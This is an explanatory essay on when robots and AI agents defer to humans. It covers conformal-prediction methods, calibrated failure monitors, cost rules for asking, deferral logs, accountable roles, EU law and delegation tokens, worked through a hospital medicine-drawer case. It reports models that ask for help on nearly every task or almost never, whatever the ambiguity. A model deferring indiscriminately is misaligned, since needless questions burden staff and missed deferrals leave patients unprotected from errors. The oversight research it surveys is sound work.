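On average, over many new situations like the calibration cases, the set is guaranteed to contain the right step at least 90% of the time. If the helper always picks the right step when it is offered, and the robot can carry out the steps, the robot also completes at least 90% of its tasks. If the robot asks and the right step isn't among the options, the helper stops the robot. The dangerous case is a set with a single, wrong step, because the robot then acts without asking.

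A high average success rate can hide the failures a hospital worries about. Suppose 50 of 1,000 doses involve a mismatched wristband. A robot that handled the other 950 perfectly but opened the drawer for all 50 wrong patients would have a 95% success rate, well above the target. To get a guarantee for mismatches, the hospital would have to calibrate on mismatches alone.

The calibration sample can also be unrepresentative by chance. With 99 cases and a 10% allowance, about one sample in a hundred would leave the true success rate at roughly 82% or lower. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter allowance, so that the true success rate would meet the target for 99% of possible samples. Labelling 400 cases took them about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones, which seems like little work.

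The guarantee may not hold if the environment changes, even if the robot only moves to a ward with different wristbands, because the new situations no longer come from the same source as the calibration cases. It also doesn't cover misperceived objects, since KnowNo assumes that its text description of the scene is correct. If the camera misreads a wristband as a match, the planner can confidently choose an action that fits the description but is wrong for the patient. The guarantee also assumes that the helper makes no mistakes, but real nurses can make them.

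### How often KnowNo asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots in two settings. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot followed instructions such as putting "the bowl" in the microwave when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. At a table, a robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's partly stated preferences. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and with a robot that never asks.

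| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen (target 85%): KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen: simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen: never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting (target 75%): KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting: simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting: never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

Asking clearly helped, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the simpler method to produce equally good plans. But in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks although 87% of its plans were right, presumably because it failed to carry out some correct plans, a kind of failure the guarantee doesn't cover.

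The help rates are very high. Ren and colleagues wrote many of the instructions to be ambiguous, so an ordinary ward round should produce fewer questions. Still, staff would soon stop using a robot that asked for help with two-thirds of its tasks.

On harder instructions, KnowNo and two related methods mostly asked either always or never, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested them in *AmbiK*, using models up to GPT-4 and 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ in one detail, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when there are several. In most set-ups, telling the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" worked better. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the models, especially GPT, put far more probability on their top option than on the rest, which leaves little uncertainty to measure.

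These models are old, but their age is only part of the problem. A robot that asks every time still satisfies KnowNo's guarantee, because calibration only controls how often the prediction set omits the right step. To ask useful questions, the robot also needs a model whose scores differ between clear and unclear cases. *CoFineLLM* (2025) therefore fine-tunes the planner for conformal prediction.

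### Policies that turn images into motion

KnowNo needs a short list of steps to choose from, which a vision-language-action policy lacks because it maps camera images and an instruction directly to motion. The policy's mistakes also tend to build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from a cup. Most successors to KnowNo for these policies therefore compute a running score for trouble and raise an alarm when it crosses a calibrated cutoff. The alarm can stop the robot or call a person.

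*SAFE* (2025) computes its score from the policy's internal activity. A small network learns from successful and failed attempts which patterns precede failure, then looks for those patterns in tasks it hasn't seen. Across four simulated tests on unseen tasks, its better version ranked a failed attempt above a successful one 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best alternative reached 74%. Scores based on the probabilities of the policy's output, the closest equivalent to KnowNo's, reached 54% to 62%.

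However, the guarantee in *SAFE* is different from KnowNo's. *SAFE* calibrates its cutoff on successful attempts, so it limits how often the alarm interrupts a robot that is doing fine, but not how many failures the alarm misses. The same is true of *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which raises an alarm only when two separate warning signals agree, and of *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which keeps a running estimate of the chance of success. For a medicine robot, missed failures matter more than needless deferrals.

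A guarantee against missed deferrals can be just as disappointing on its own. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) ran a robot arm in a toy kitchen and had an annotator mark every step where the arm wasn't making progress and needed help. They calibrated a conformal cutoff to miss at most 20% of those steps, and compared it with small networks that learned when to ask from how uncertainty varied within each step.

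| Trigger | Requests that were needed | Needed requests it made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal cutoff on uncertainty | 32% | 82% |
| Network trained on labelled steps | 80% | 78% |
| Network trained only on success or failure | 85% | 19% |

The conformal cutoff stayed within its guaranteed miss rate, missing 18% of the cases where the robot needed help, but two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary. The network trained on labelled steps missed slightly more cases and made far fewer unnecessary requests. However, someone had to label every step, and the labels were a matter of judgment. The network trained only on whether each attempt succeeded required less labelling, but it rarely asked for help.

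In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the builder sets a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures to catch before they happen. The software searches for a cutoff that meets both targets and reports if there isn't one. The monitor learns only from the part of each failed attempt before the failure, because later data would teach it to recognize a dropped bowl rather than one about to drop.

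They repeated the test 14 times with different divisions into familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In 4 to 7 of the 14, depending on the targets, no cutoff qualified. That result is useful to a hospital because it comes before the robot arrives. When a cutoff did qualify, both limits held on familiar tasks every time. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of cases and the detection limit in 57–90%. One of the standard methods used for comparison always returned a cutoff, but on unfamiliar tasks it met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of cases.

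*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, the closest successor to KnowNo. R2-VLA predicts how far the policy's next movement is from what an expert would do, and asks the expert when the predicted gap is too large. To set the cutoff, the researchers run whole tasks with each of many candidates, count the failures, and test whether so few could be luck. For example, if the limit is 20%, a system that really failed 20% of the time would have 10 or fewer failures in 100 runs only about 0.6% of the time. The actual test is stricter, because trying many cutoffs makes a lucky result more likely. From the cutoffs that pass, the researchers choose the one with which the robot asks least often.

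| Policy | Success alone | Success with help | Decisions on which it asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

R2-VLA met its success target in 11 of 12 tests. Its choice of when to ask also helped, since asking equally often at random moments raised π0-FAST's success only to 65.5%. But the tests were simulated, and the expert was another trained policy that could answer instantly and without limit. A person who had to answer half of a robot's movement decisions would effectively be operating it. The result supports tying the cutoff to whole-task failure, but it doesn't support putting a person in the expert's place.

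Testing whole tasks also takes many runs when the tolerable failure rate is low. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails at most 1% of the time, a builder needs 299 runs without a failure. For 0.1%, the builder needs about 3,000. Wrong-patient errors should be much rarer than that, so calibration can't replace a rule requiring a wristband check.

### When a question is worth its cost

All these methods require someone to choose an acceptable error rate. Ten per cent might do for sorting toy food, but it would be far too high for medicines. The choice depends on how serious an error would be, how much of a burden a question would be, and how much the human would help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) accounts for the human's help by having the robot estimate both its own likely progress and the benefit of assistance.

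A simple rule combines them. Let p be the chance that the robot is wrong if it acts alone, and q the chance that the decision is wrong after a human has answered. Let L be the loss from an error, and c the cost of asking and waiting, in the same units. Acting alone has an expected cost of pL, and asking has an expected cost of c + qL. The robot should ask when

(p − q)L > c

Suppose p = 0.02, q = 0.005 and L = 10,000. Asking lowers the expected loss from 200 to 50, so it is worthwhile if interrupting the nurse and delaying the dose add less than 150 to the loss. If they add 40, the robot should ask. If they add 200, because the nurse is in the middle of a resuscitation, the robot shouldn't ask that nurse.

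The value of asking shrinks as the human's error rate approaches the robot's:

| Human's chance of error (q) | Most that asking is worth |
| --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 150 |
| 0.010 | 100 |
| 0.015 | 50 |
| 0.019 | 10 |
| 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.030 | −100 |

At q = 0.02, asking doesn't help even if it takes no time or effort, and at higher values it does harm. This could happen even when everyone is competent. If the nurse sees only the robot's summary, and that summary is based on a misread wristband, the nurse will tend to repeat the robot's mistake.

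Pathak and Krishna use a fuller version of the rule, in which the human can also give a vague answer that leaves the robot as unsure as before. Their simulation assigns a penalty of 10 to a wrong repair and 3 to a question, and the scripted human is right 80% of the time, vague 15% and wrong 5%. Under these settings, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for a question is 1, that threshold rises to 82%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask. In the hospital example, a 15% chance of a vague answer would lower the value of asking from 150 to 120.

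The models they tested didn't weigh costs like this. On failed grasps, the best policy for the two models they studied most closely was to stop asking once a question cost more than about 5.3, but one of the two asked every time at every cost from 1 to 10. Another model, from the Llama family, asked in only 19–29% of cases, however low the cost. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence. A builder should therefore put the formula in the gate, outside the model.

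Both p and q should be estimated for each case, because using averages loses most of the benefit. Suppose the robot would get 20 of 1,000 doses wrong, and a monitor can flag 50 doses that include 15 of those errors. For the flagged doses, p is 0.3 and asking is worth up to 2,950 each. For the other 950, p is about 0.005, roughly the same as the nurse's error rate q, so asking is worth almost nothing. The nurse will probably also make more errors on the flagged doses, but even if q is 0.1 for them, asking is worth up to 2,000 each.

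The value of q should include misunderstandings, because some of what looks like human error may be the robot misinterpreting correct information. When the scripted human named the cause of a failure in the robot's own vocabulary, one model reached the right diagnosis 79% of the time. This fell to 54% when the human gave the same information in everyday language, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers".

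The robot may also be able to get the information it needs more easily from its own sensors than from a person. In the same simulation, a simple classifier could identify why a grasp had failed 99% of the time from the robot's force sensors, but image classifiers never got above 55%. When given the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six models beat the baseline of always guessing the most common cause. None had done so from images. A ward robot should likewise scan the wristband a second time before it calls anyone.

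### Requiring more confidence when more is at stake

The cost rule assumes that the robot may act if it is likely enough to be right. For a medicine, the robot also needs authority. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) combines doubt, consequence and authority in a "delegation envelope", a region of actions that an institution has approved in advance. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it.

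An action is inside the envelope only if the agent understood the task, relied on acceptable evidence, followed a permitted method and had the authority to act. In practice the agent can't be certain of any of these, so the envelope requires a minimum probability that all four conditions hold, and that minimum is higher for more severe actions. Severity could be based on the action's irreversibility class.

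Requiring all four conditions together is stricter than it sounds, because a robot that is 99% sure of each is only 96% sure of them all, if the four are independent. That might be enough to straighten a pillow, but not to unlock a medicine drawer. As with SafeGate's rules, confidence on one condition can't make up for failure on another.

Armesto and Kolb leave the thresholds to the institution. The cost rule offers one way to set them, because rearranging it shows that the robot may act alone when its confidence is at least 1 − q − c/L. With q = 0.005 and a cost of 50 per question, this gives:

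| Loss from an error (L) | Confidence needed to act alone |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 94.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.45% |

A robot that is 98% sure would act alone in the first row and ask in the other two. However large the loss, the required confidence never exceeds 99.5%, the human's own accuracy, because above that level the human is more likely to be wrong than the robot. A hospital may still want a human to decide for accountability, but it shouldn't expect fewer errors as a result.

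The envelope covers sequences as well as single actions, since steps that are each permitted may be forbidden together. For example, an institution may let a person draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb offer a framework but no experiments, and the hard part is estimating the four probabilities. If a language model supplies them, they have all the same problems as the model's confidence estimates.

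### Signs of miscalibration in the deferral log

There seems to be little published work on deferral logs. Based on the arithmetic above, the log should record the robot's preferred step for each action, its confidence, the cutoff and, if the robot asked a human, the human's answer.

The most obvious sign that a robot's uncertainty measure isn't working is an ask rate that stays near 0% or 100% whatever the robot is doing, as in the tests by Ivanova and colleagues. An ask rate that is the same for handling pillows as for handling medicines is almost as bad. Identical confidence on every entry is another bad sign.

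The next check groups the requests by confidence and compares them with the human's answers. When the robot was 70% sure of its preferred step, the human should have chosen that step about 70% of the time. If the human chose it 95% of the time, the robot is underconfident and asks needlessly. If the figure is 40%, the robot is overconfident and has probably been acting alone on cases it should have asked about. An approver who says yes to everything will make any robot look underconfident. KnowNo's raw scores don't need to pass this check, because KnowNo corrects for them. It passes its own test if the right step is missing from the set no more often than the allowance permits.

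A high approval rate doesn't prove that the calibration is off. Podolinsky and colleagues give a formula for the share of alarms that are real, and that share depends heavily on how common failures are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 drawer openings would be wrong, and that a monitor catches 80% of those and raises false alarms on 10% of the rest. It produces 16 real alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% of its requests to the nurse concern real errors. The nurse approves about six requests out of seven even though the monitor is working as specified.

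The same calculation gives a baseline of 114 questions per 1,000 openings. If the log shows 250 after the pharmacy changes its packaging, the robot is probably encountering situations unlike those in its calibration set. A fall to 30 is more worrying because nobody will complain about questions the robot doesn't ask. Either change is a reason to recalibrate on fresh cases. Liu and colleagues recalibrate whenever they add expert corrections to the robot's memory, since even that changes how the policy behaves.

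The record of questions omits the most serious errors, which happen when the robot wrongly acts alone. There is then no human answer to compare with, and the mistake may surface only as an incident, if at all. The hospital must therefore have someone check a large random sample of the actions the robot took alone. If a hundred checked actions contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is worse than the robot's rate in the cost example.

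## Deciding which human is accountable

When the gate defers an action, the question has to reach a person who can decide on it and will answer for the decision afterwards. For the medicine drawer there are at least seven candidates:

- the person who gave the order, who in a hospital is already two people: the doctor who prescribed the medicine and the nurse who asked the robot to open the drawer
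- the sponsor, here the pharmacy lead
- the technical owner, an engineer who manages the scheduling agent's settings and credentials
- the operator on duty, who watches the robots from a control room
- the hospital, as the organisation that deployed the robot
- the robot's manufacturer
- the patient, as the affected person

The hospital and the manufacturer can pay damages, but neither organization can check a patient's wristband, so an individual has to make the decision. The sponsor is a tempting choice because the software already stores the sponsor's name.

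### What a sponsor answers for

The sponsor role comes from software administration. In Entra Agent ID, a service that gives agents their own accounts and permissions, Microsoft requires each agent identity to have at least one sponsor from creation. The sponsor represents the business side, decides whether the organisation still needs the agent, and requests and justifies its access. In a security incident, the sponsor may judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected and authorise its suspension. An agent can also have a separate technical owner, who manages settings and credentials, but this role is optional.

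Separating these two roles suits the scheduling agent. The pharmacy lead knows which medicine rounds the hospital needs but has no reason to handle credentials, and the engineer who handles the credentials shouldn't choose which medicines a robot may carry.

However, the sponsor field may just name whoever set up the software, because a person who creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor automatically becomes its sponsor. A group can also be a sponsor, and then every member has the sponsor's rights. This works well for an access review, but when an urgent question comes from a bedside, each member of a group of forty may assume that someone else is answering it.

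Sponsors also move or leave, and Microsoft wants organisations to ensure that someone takes over. The sponsor's line manager is the obvious successor, but the hospital would have to appoint that person as sponsor, because Entra's "manager" role does not allow someone to modify or delete an agent. The successor also needs to know the work. If the pharmacy lead reports to a finance director, an automatic handover would make the finance director accountable for the medicine rounds.

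These duties all concern permissions and the agent's lifecycle, and can usually wait a day. A robot at a bedside may need a decision within a minute or two, from someone who can see what is going on. The sponsor's main emergency power, disabling the scheduling agent, is also too broad. It would stop every round the agent plans, on every ward, and wouldn't settle what a robot with a half-open drawer should do next. Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself on whether a sponsor can then switch the agent back on, which a hospital would want to know before relying on this power. All of Entra's roles also belong to people who manage the agent, with none for the person it acts on.

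The pharmacy lead should therefore be accountable for the standing decisions, such as which medicines the robots carry and which rules the gate enforces, and someone else for the decision about this drawer and this patient.

### Four tests for the right person

Four tests help to find that person:

1. **Authority over the thing affected.** The person must have the right to decide about it, which is different from having the technical means. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a pre-draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, point out that a system can perform a task accurately and still be outside its authority. The same is true of an engineer with an administrator's password.
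2. **Enough knowledge.** The person must know the fact that is in doubt, or be able to find it out.
3. **Power to stop the action.** When the person answers no, the drawer must stay shut.
4. **Reachability in time.** The person must be able to answer within the time budget.

Chiodo and colleagues cite a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, who require the overseer to have understanding, the power to intervene, the self-control to act on their own judgment, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Understanding and power appear in both lists. The hospital has to address self-control and intentions when it chooses and trains its staff, because a robot can't check them at the bedside.

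The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, which Chiodo and colleagues use as a case study, shows that a process can involve several people without anyone being in a position to decide. The alarm system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty, who was on the third day of the job, had to phone a guard to check the attic, and the guard climbed to the wrong one, in the adjacent building. The employee then called a manager, who couldn't be reached at first. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. No AI was involved, but a robot's request for approval could easily stall in the same way if the first person lacks the knowledge to decide, the second doesn't know the location, and the person with authority can't be reached.

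For the drawer, the individual candidates compare like this:

| Candidate | Authority | Knowledge | Power to stop | Reachable in a minute or two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribing doctor | Over the prescription | Of the drug, not of who is in the bed | Only through someone else | Perhaps |
| Nurse at the bedside | To identify the patient and give or withhold the dose, if the hospital's rules say so | Can examine the patient | Yes, if the robot obeys the nurse | Yes |
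| Pharmacy lead (sponsor) | Over the rounds | Not of this patient | By disabling the whole agent | Not at night |
| Technical owner | Over the agent's settings | No | By disabling the whole agent | Perhaps |
| Operator on duty | Over the robot's movements | Only what the cameras show | Yes | Yes |
| Patient | Over their own body | Of their own name, probably not of the drug | By refusing to take it | Yes, if awake |

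Only the nurse can pass all four tests. For that to happen, the hospital must first give ward nurses the authority to resolve a mismatch, and the robot must treat a nurse's answer as binding even though the nurse is outside the delegation chain.

The nurse also asked for the drawer, so under this arrangement the nurse approves their own request. None of the four tests checks whether the approver is independent of the requester. HDP-P, the specification from Helixar Labs, addresses this by requiring two humans for its most dangerous class of action. In the hospital, the second person could be the pharmacist on duty, who can't see the patient but can check whether the order makes sense. Having two people check different facts seems more useful than having them both look at the same screen.

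It also helps to split the question. The nurse should answer "Who is in this bed?", and the pharmacist or the doctor should answer "Is this drug right for that person?" The sponsor should decide whether the robots keep working while the wristband printer is producing bad labels, and that decision can wait until morning if the robots stop handling medicines in the meantime. If nobody passes all four tests for a question at three in the morning, the robot shouldn't be doing that job at that hour.

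### Why the sponsor can't consent for the patient

Suppose the pharmacy lead does answer the phone and approves the dose. The hospital has now authorised it, but the patient still hasn't agreed to take it.

Authority and consent come from different people. According to Bucci and Lu, an automated system can exercise only authority that comes from a principal with the relevant right to act. The hospital owns the medicine and employs the staff, so the pharmacy lead can pass on the right to unlock a drawer. In ordinary care, the hospital has no right to decide what a competent adult swallows, so the pharmacy lead can't pass that right on, even if every grant of authority is carefully recorded.

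One might hope that the patient's agreement on admission travels down the chain alongside the hospital's authority. Haklidir argues that it loses meaning on the way. Haklidir writes each hand-over as

Cᵢ = fᵢ(Cᵢ₋₁, δᵢ, εᵢ)

Here Cᵢ₋₁ is the consent as it stood before the hand-over, and fᵢ is how the delegating agent passes it on. The term δᵢ is the drift between what that agent meant and what the next one understood, and εᵢ is whatever has changed in the surroundings since the person agreed. Nobody can compute this as it stands, but Haklidir offers it as a way to track where the losses occur.

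In Haklidir's hospital case, the patient who agreed to "daily care assistance" may have changed their mind before the bedside robot arrives with a tablet. The bedside robot never had access to the conversation in which the patient agreed, or to the preferences and conditions that came with it. And although each robot read the instruction reasonably, together they have arrived at something the patient may never have meant. (The score in which Haklidir combines such losses has problems of its own, but the account of how they arise doesn't depend on it.)

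The same thing can happen when the organisation has approved everything properly. In another of Haklidir's cases, a factory worker agrees to share a workspace with a collaborative robot, which then signals a logistics robot to reroute materials, changing the layout around the worker without notice. The factory may well have authorised the rerouting, but the worker agreed only to the first robot's presence.

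Haklidir proposes storing consent as a record with six parts: who agreed, to which actions, in which places or on which parts of the body, for how long, with what exclusions, and whether anyone may pass the consent on, which defaults to no. Taken literally, that default would end the hospital case at the first hand-over, unless the patient had agreed to let the robot nurse bring in others. That seems right for medicines, but patients would soon get frustrated if they also had to approve every robot that carried a pillow.

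Haklidir also proposes a measure of "scope creep", the share of what the last robot may do that the person never agreed to:

scope creep = 1 − (permissions within the original consent ÷ all the last robot's permissions)

Suppose the bedside robot has 20 permissions, and the patient agreed to all of them except giving medicine. The scope creep is only 1 − 19/20 = 0.05, even though the one excess permission is the one that could hurt the patient. Checking the list of agreed actions would catch it, so the overall figure is useful only for spotting chains where a large share of the permissions were never agreed to.

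If the patient's wristband doesn't match the order, the consent on record may be someone else's, so the nurse has to identify the patient before anyone can look up what the patient agreed to.

A patient can refuse a dose, but consenting to it doesn't make it correct, because the patient may not know that it is the wrong tablet. Some patients are also unconscious or too confused to consent, and Haklidir notes that emergency medicine relies on presumed consent. Haklidir separately warns about robots that infer consent from behaviour, because every later hand-over then relies on consent that nobody gave. If a patient can't answer, the ward robot should call the nurse rather than guess.

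### What the law requires

European law has many useful rules on human oversight, but much of it won't apply to hospital robots before 2028, and very little of it covers agents that instruct other agents.

The EU AI Act puts duties on both the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. The current wording of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state. *Article 26*, also published by the Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

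Together these articles nearly meet the tests for authority, knowledge and power to stop. Neither sets a time limit for reaching the overseer. They also don't generally require anyone to approve an action in advance, so a person who watches and can press stop may be enough. Chiodo and colleagues complain that UK and EU law focuses on this kind of trivial monitoring.

Article 14 has one exception that resembles deferral. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although law enforcement and border control can be exempt. The hospital could reasonably adopt the same rule for wristband scans, which aren't remote biometric identification but carry the same sort of risk of mistaken identity.

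The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A model on sale before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

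For robots, a bigger change than the delay is that the Omnibus moved machinery into a part of the Act where Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The list of provisions to match includes the section containing Article 14 but not Article 26. Manufacturers will therefore have to build robots that people can oversee, but Article 26's duty to assign that oversight to someone with training and authority may have no direct counterpart. Other law, such as workplace safety law, may fill some of the gap. Medical devices stay in the part of the Act where both articles apply, so a ward robot that counts as a medical device could still come under them.

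The amended Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of AI models, tools and services that go into it. The agreement covers the information and technical access the companies owe each other, but it doesn't determine which human decides when the scheduling agent instructs the fleet planner. Haklidir, writing before the Omnibus, also found nothing in the Act about a high-risk system delegating to another system.

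The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and mostly binds manufacturers. If a machine's behaviour can evolve, its control system must not cause it to act beyond its defined task and movement space. Where relevant, the machine must also explain to operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. "Operator" includes anyone who operates, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so a nurse who pushes the robot out of the way may be one. The patient is an "exposed person" if any part of their body is in the danger zone. The regulation protects exposed persons from injury, but Haklidir notes that it doesn't require a robot to check that they have agreed to anything.

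The regulation also provides for a human supervisor of autonomous mobile machines. According to CEMA, a trade association for farm machinery makers, the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it. But a supervisor who receives an alert about a wristband still can't see who is in the bed.

The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole, which would plausibly cover several ward robots under one fleet planner. It is less clear how this requirement applies to a language-model agent that another company supplies and keeps updating. Connecting new equipment may also change who counts as the manufacturer. HMS Networks, a vendor of industrial communications equipment, advises that a user who creates new hazards by integrating a new type of machine becomes the manufacturer of the combined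 system. A hospital that assembles its own fleet from several suppliers should take legal advice on this before the robots arrive.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation after harm and extends to software and AI. Haklidir objects that it requires a defect, while harm in a chain of components can come from small shifts that add up. Suppose the scheduling agent orders a dose for the patient in bed 12 and the fleet planner turns that into a location, but the patient has since swapped beds with someone else. The tablet could reach the wrong person even though no component malfunctioned. A court might decide that failing to check identity at the bedside is itself a defect, but the injured patient would first have to work out whose product should have made that check.

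Road traffic law has gone further in assigning roles. Germany's 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that somebody performs this role. This arrangement is very close to deferral, and it assumes that the vehicle asks the person directly, with no other agents in between to summarise the question, delay it or answer it themselves.

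### A name on every action

One side wants a named human to be accountable for every consequential act. Microsoft's mandatory sponsor and HDP-P's signed tokens are both close to this position. Naming someone gives those affected, such as an injured patient, a person to ask for an explanation. Bucci and Lu add that if nobody can trace an action back to the principal who authorised it, the basis for the action becomes unclear.

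Others worry that the person named as accountable will take the blame for a faulty system while the system stays in use. Madeleine Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in 2019, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

Chiodo and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an employee at the wheel ready to take over. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left but warned the employee with only 0.2 seconds left, about the minimum time a person needs to react. The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the employee bore the criminal and civil liability, and Uber bore none.

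The case is mixed. The employee had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and someone watching the road might have braked. But the job required staying ready to take over during long stretches with nothing to do, which people are bad at. Under the four tests, the employee had the authority and a brake pedal, but the car's warning came too late to help.

Defenders of naming an accountable person can reply that accountability differs from blame. Haklidir cites work by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that separates four kinds of responsibility gap: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. For example, the pharmacy lead could owe the public an explanation of how the medicine rounds work without being to blame for one wrong tablet. I think this distinction is sound in principle.

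In practice, though, courts and employers tend to look for the name on the record, as the Uber case suggests.

Chiodo and colleagues also describe a trade-off that makes the approval record misleading. The more a human and a machine work out a decision together, the harder it is to separate their responsibility afterwards. A single yes or no leaves the clearest trail but gives the human the least influence. A log entry that a nurse approved the dose at 08:14 proves little by itself. The log should also include what the robot showed the nurse, which answers it offered and how long the nurse had to choose. If those details show that the nurse couldn't have known better, the hospital should be accountable for how it set up the approval.

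### Advice that the vehicle can reject

By contrast, the robotaxi company Waymo doesn't let remote staff make the decision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who don't monitor vehicles continuously but respond to specific requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice. On that description, they fail the test of power to stop.

There are decent arguments for having remote workers advise the vehicle rather than control it. The vehicle has live sensors, while the worker sees the scene over a connection, and a gap in traffic they recommend may have closed by the time the advice arrives. The arrangement also protects the workers, because if they only advise, responsibility for what the car does should stay with Waymo rather than fall on someone in a call centre. Bucci and Lu draw a similar distinction for automated systems, where giving advice influences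 a decision but doesn't exercise authority.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith quotes the company's explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. According to the company, the cars can treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for a confirmation check, and a surge of these requests caused a backlog. If a car stays put until a person confirms, the distinction between advice and approval blurs, because that person's advice works as an approval even if the company calls it something else.

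Smith also speculates about the opposite possibility, that staff did respond but the cars rejected all their recommendations. In that case, no human in the exchange could have got the cars moving. The burden would have fallen on other road users and on the emergency services, which Smith describes as effectively subsidising automated vehicles.

Waymo requires its remote staff to hold driving licences, reviews their driving history and tests them for drugs, which suggests that their advice matters too. These precautions are sensible for people whose answers affect where a car goes, but they also make it harder to argue that those people have no part in the driving.

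The ward robot should follow Waymo's arrangement only in part. It should be free to reject an approval, but never a refusal from the nurse or the patient. The nurse could then always prevent a dose but never force one through alone. For example, if the nurse approves a dose and the gate then finds that the drug is out of date, the drawer should stay shut. The nurse would be accountable for identifying the patient, the pharmacist for checking the order, and the pharmacy lead for the gate's rules. The manufacturer and the hospital would remain responsible for the robot and for how all these parts work together.

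## Following the delegation chain to that human

The ward robot arrives at the bed with only a command from the fleet planner. It doesn't have the name of the nurse who can identify the patient or the pharmacist who can check the order. The robot needs proof that the authority behind the command came from a person before acting on it. To ask about the command, it also needs a person to contact and a way to reach them. Signed tokens can supply the proof, but they are much less useful for finding the right person to ask.

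### Tokens that name the person and the agent

The simplest way to give an agent access is to lend it a person's login. But if the agent unlocked a drawer with the pharmacy lead's login, the hospital's records would show that the lead had unlocked it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation. It argues instead for "on-behalf-of" arrangements, in which the agent proves what a person has allowed it to do and stays distinguishable from that person.

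Most proposals extend OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets people give one online service limited access to their account at another. OAuth can already exchange one token for another and record who is acting. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) object in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* that this exchange mainly suits servers and has no step in which the user agrees to a particular agent. Their extension includes the agent's identity in the consent request and requires the agent to prove that identity when it collects the token. According to the identity company WorkOS, the token identifies the user, the client application and the agent.

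South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, divide the information among three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its limitations.
- The delegation token, which the person signs, refers to the other two and gives the agent's permissions. It should also include conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking whether the person has withdrawn it.

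A service that receives all three can verify that the requester is an agent, whom it represents and what that person has permitted. South and colleagues advise against relying on ordinary language to set the permissions, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts. They propose having a language model translate the person's instruction into structured rules about specific resources, then having the person review those rules. For a ward robot, the rules would list particular drawers, wards and beds instead of "the usual morning medicines".

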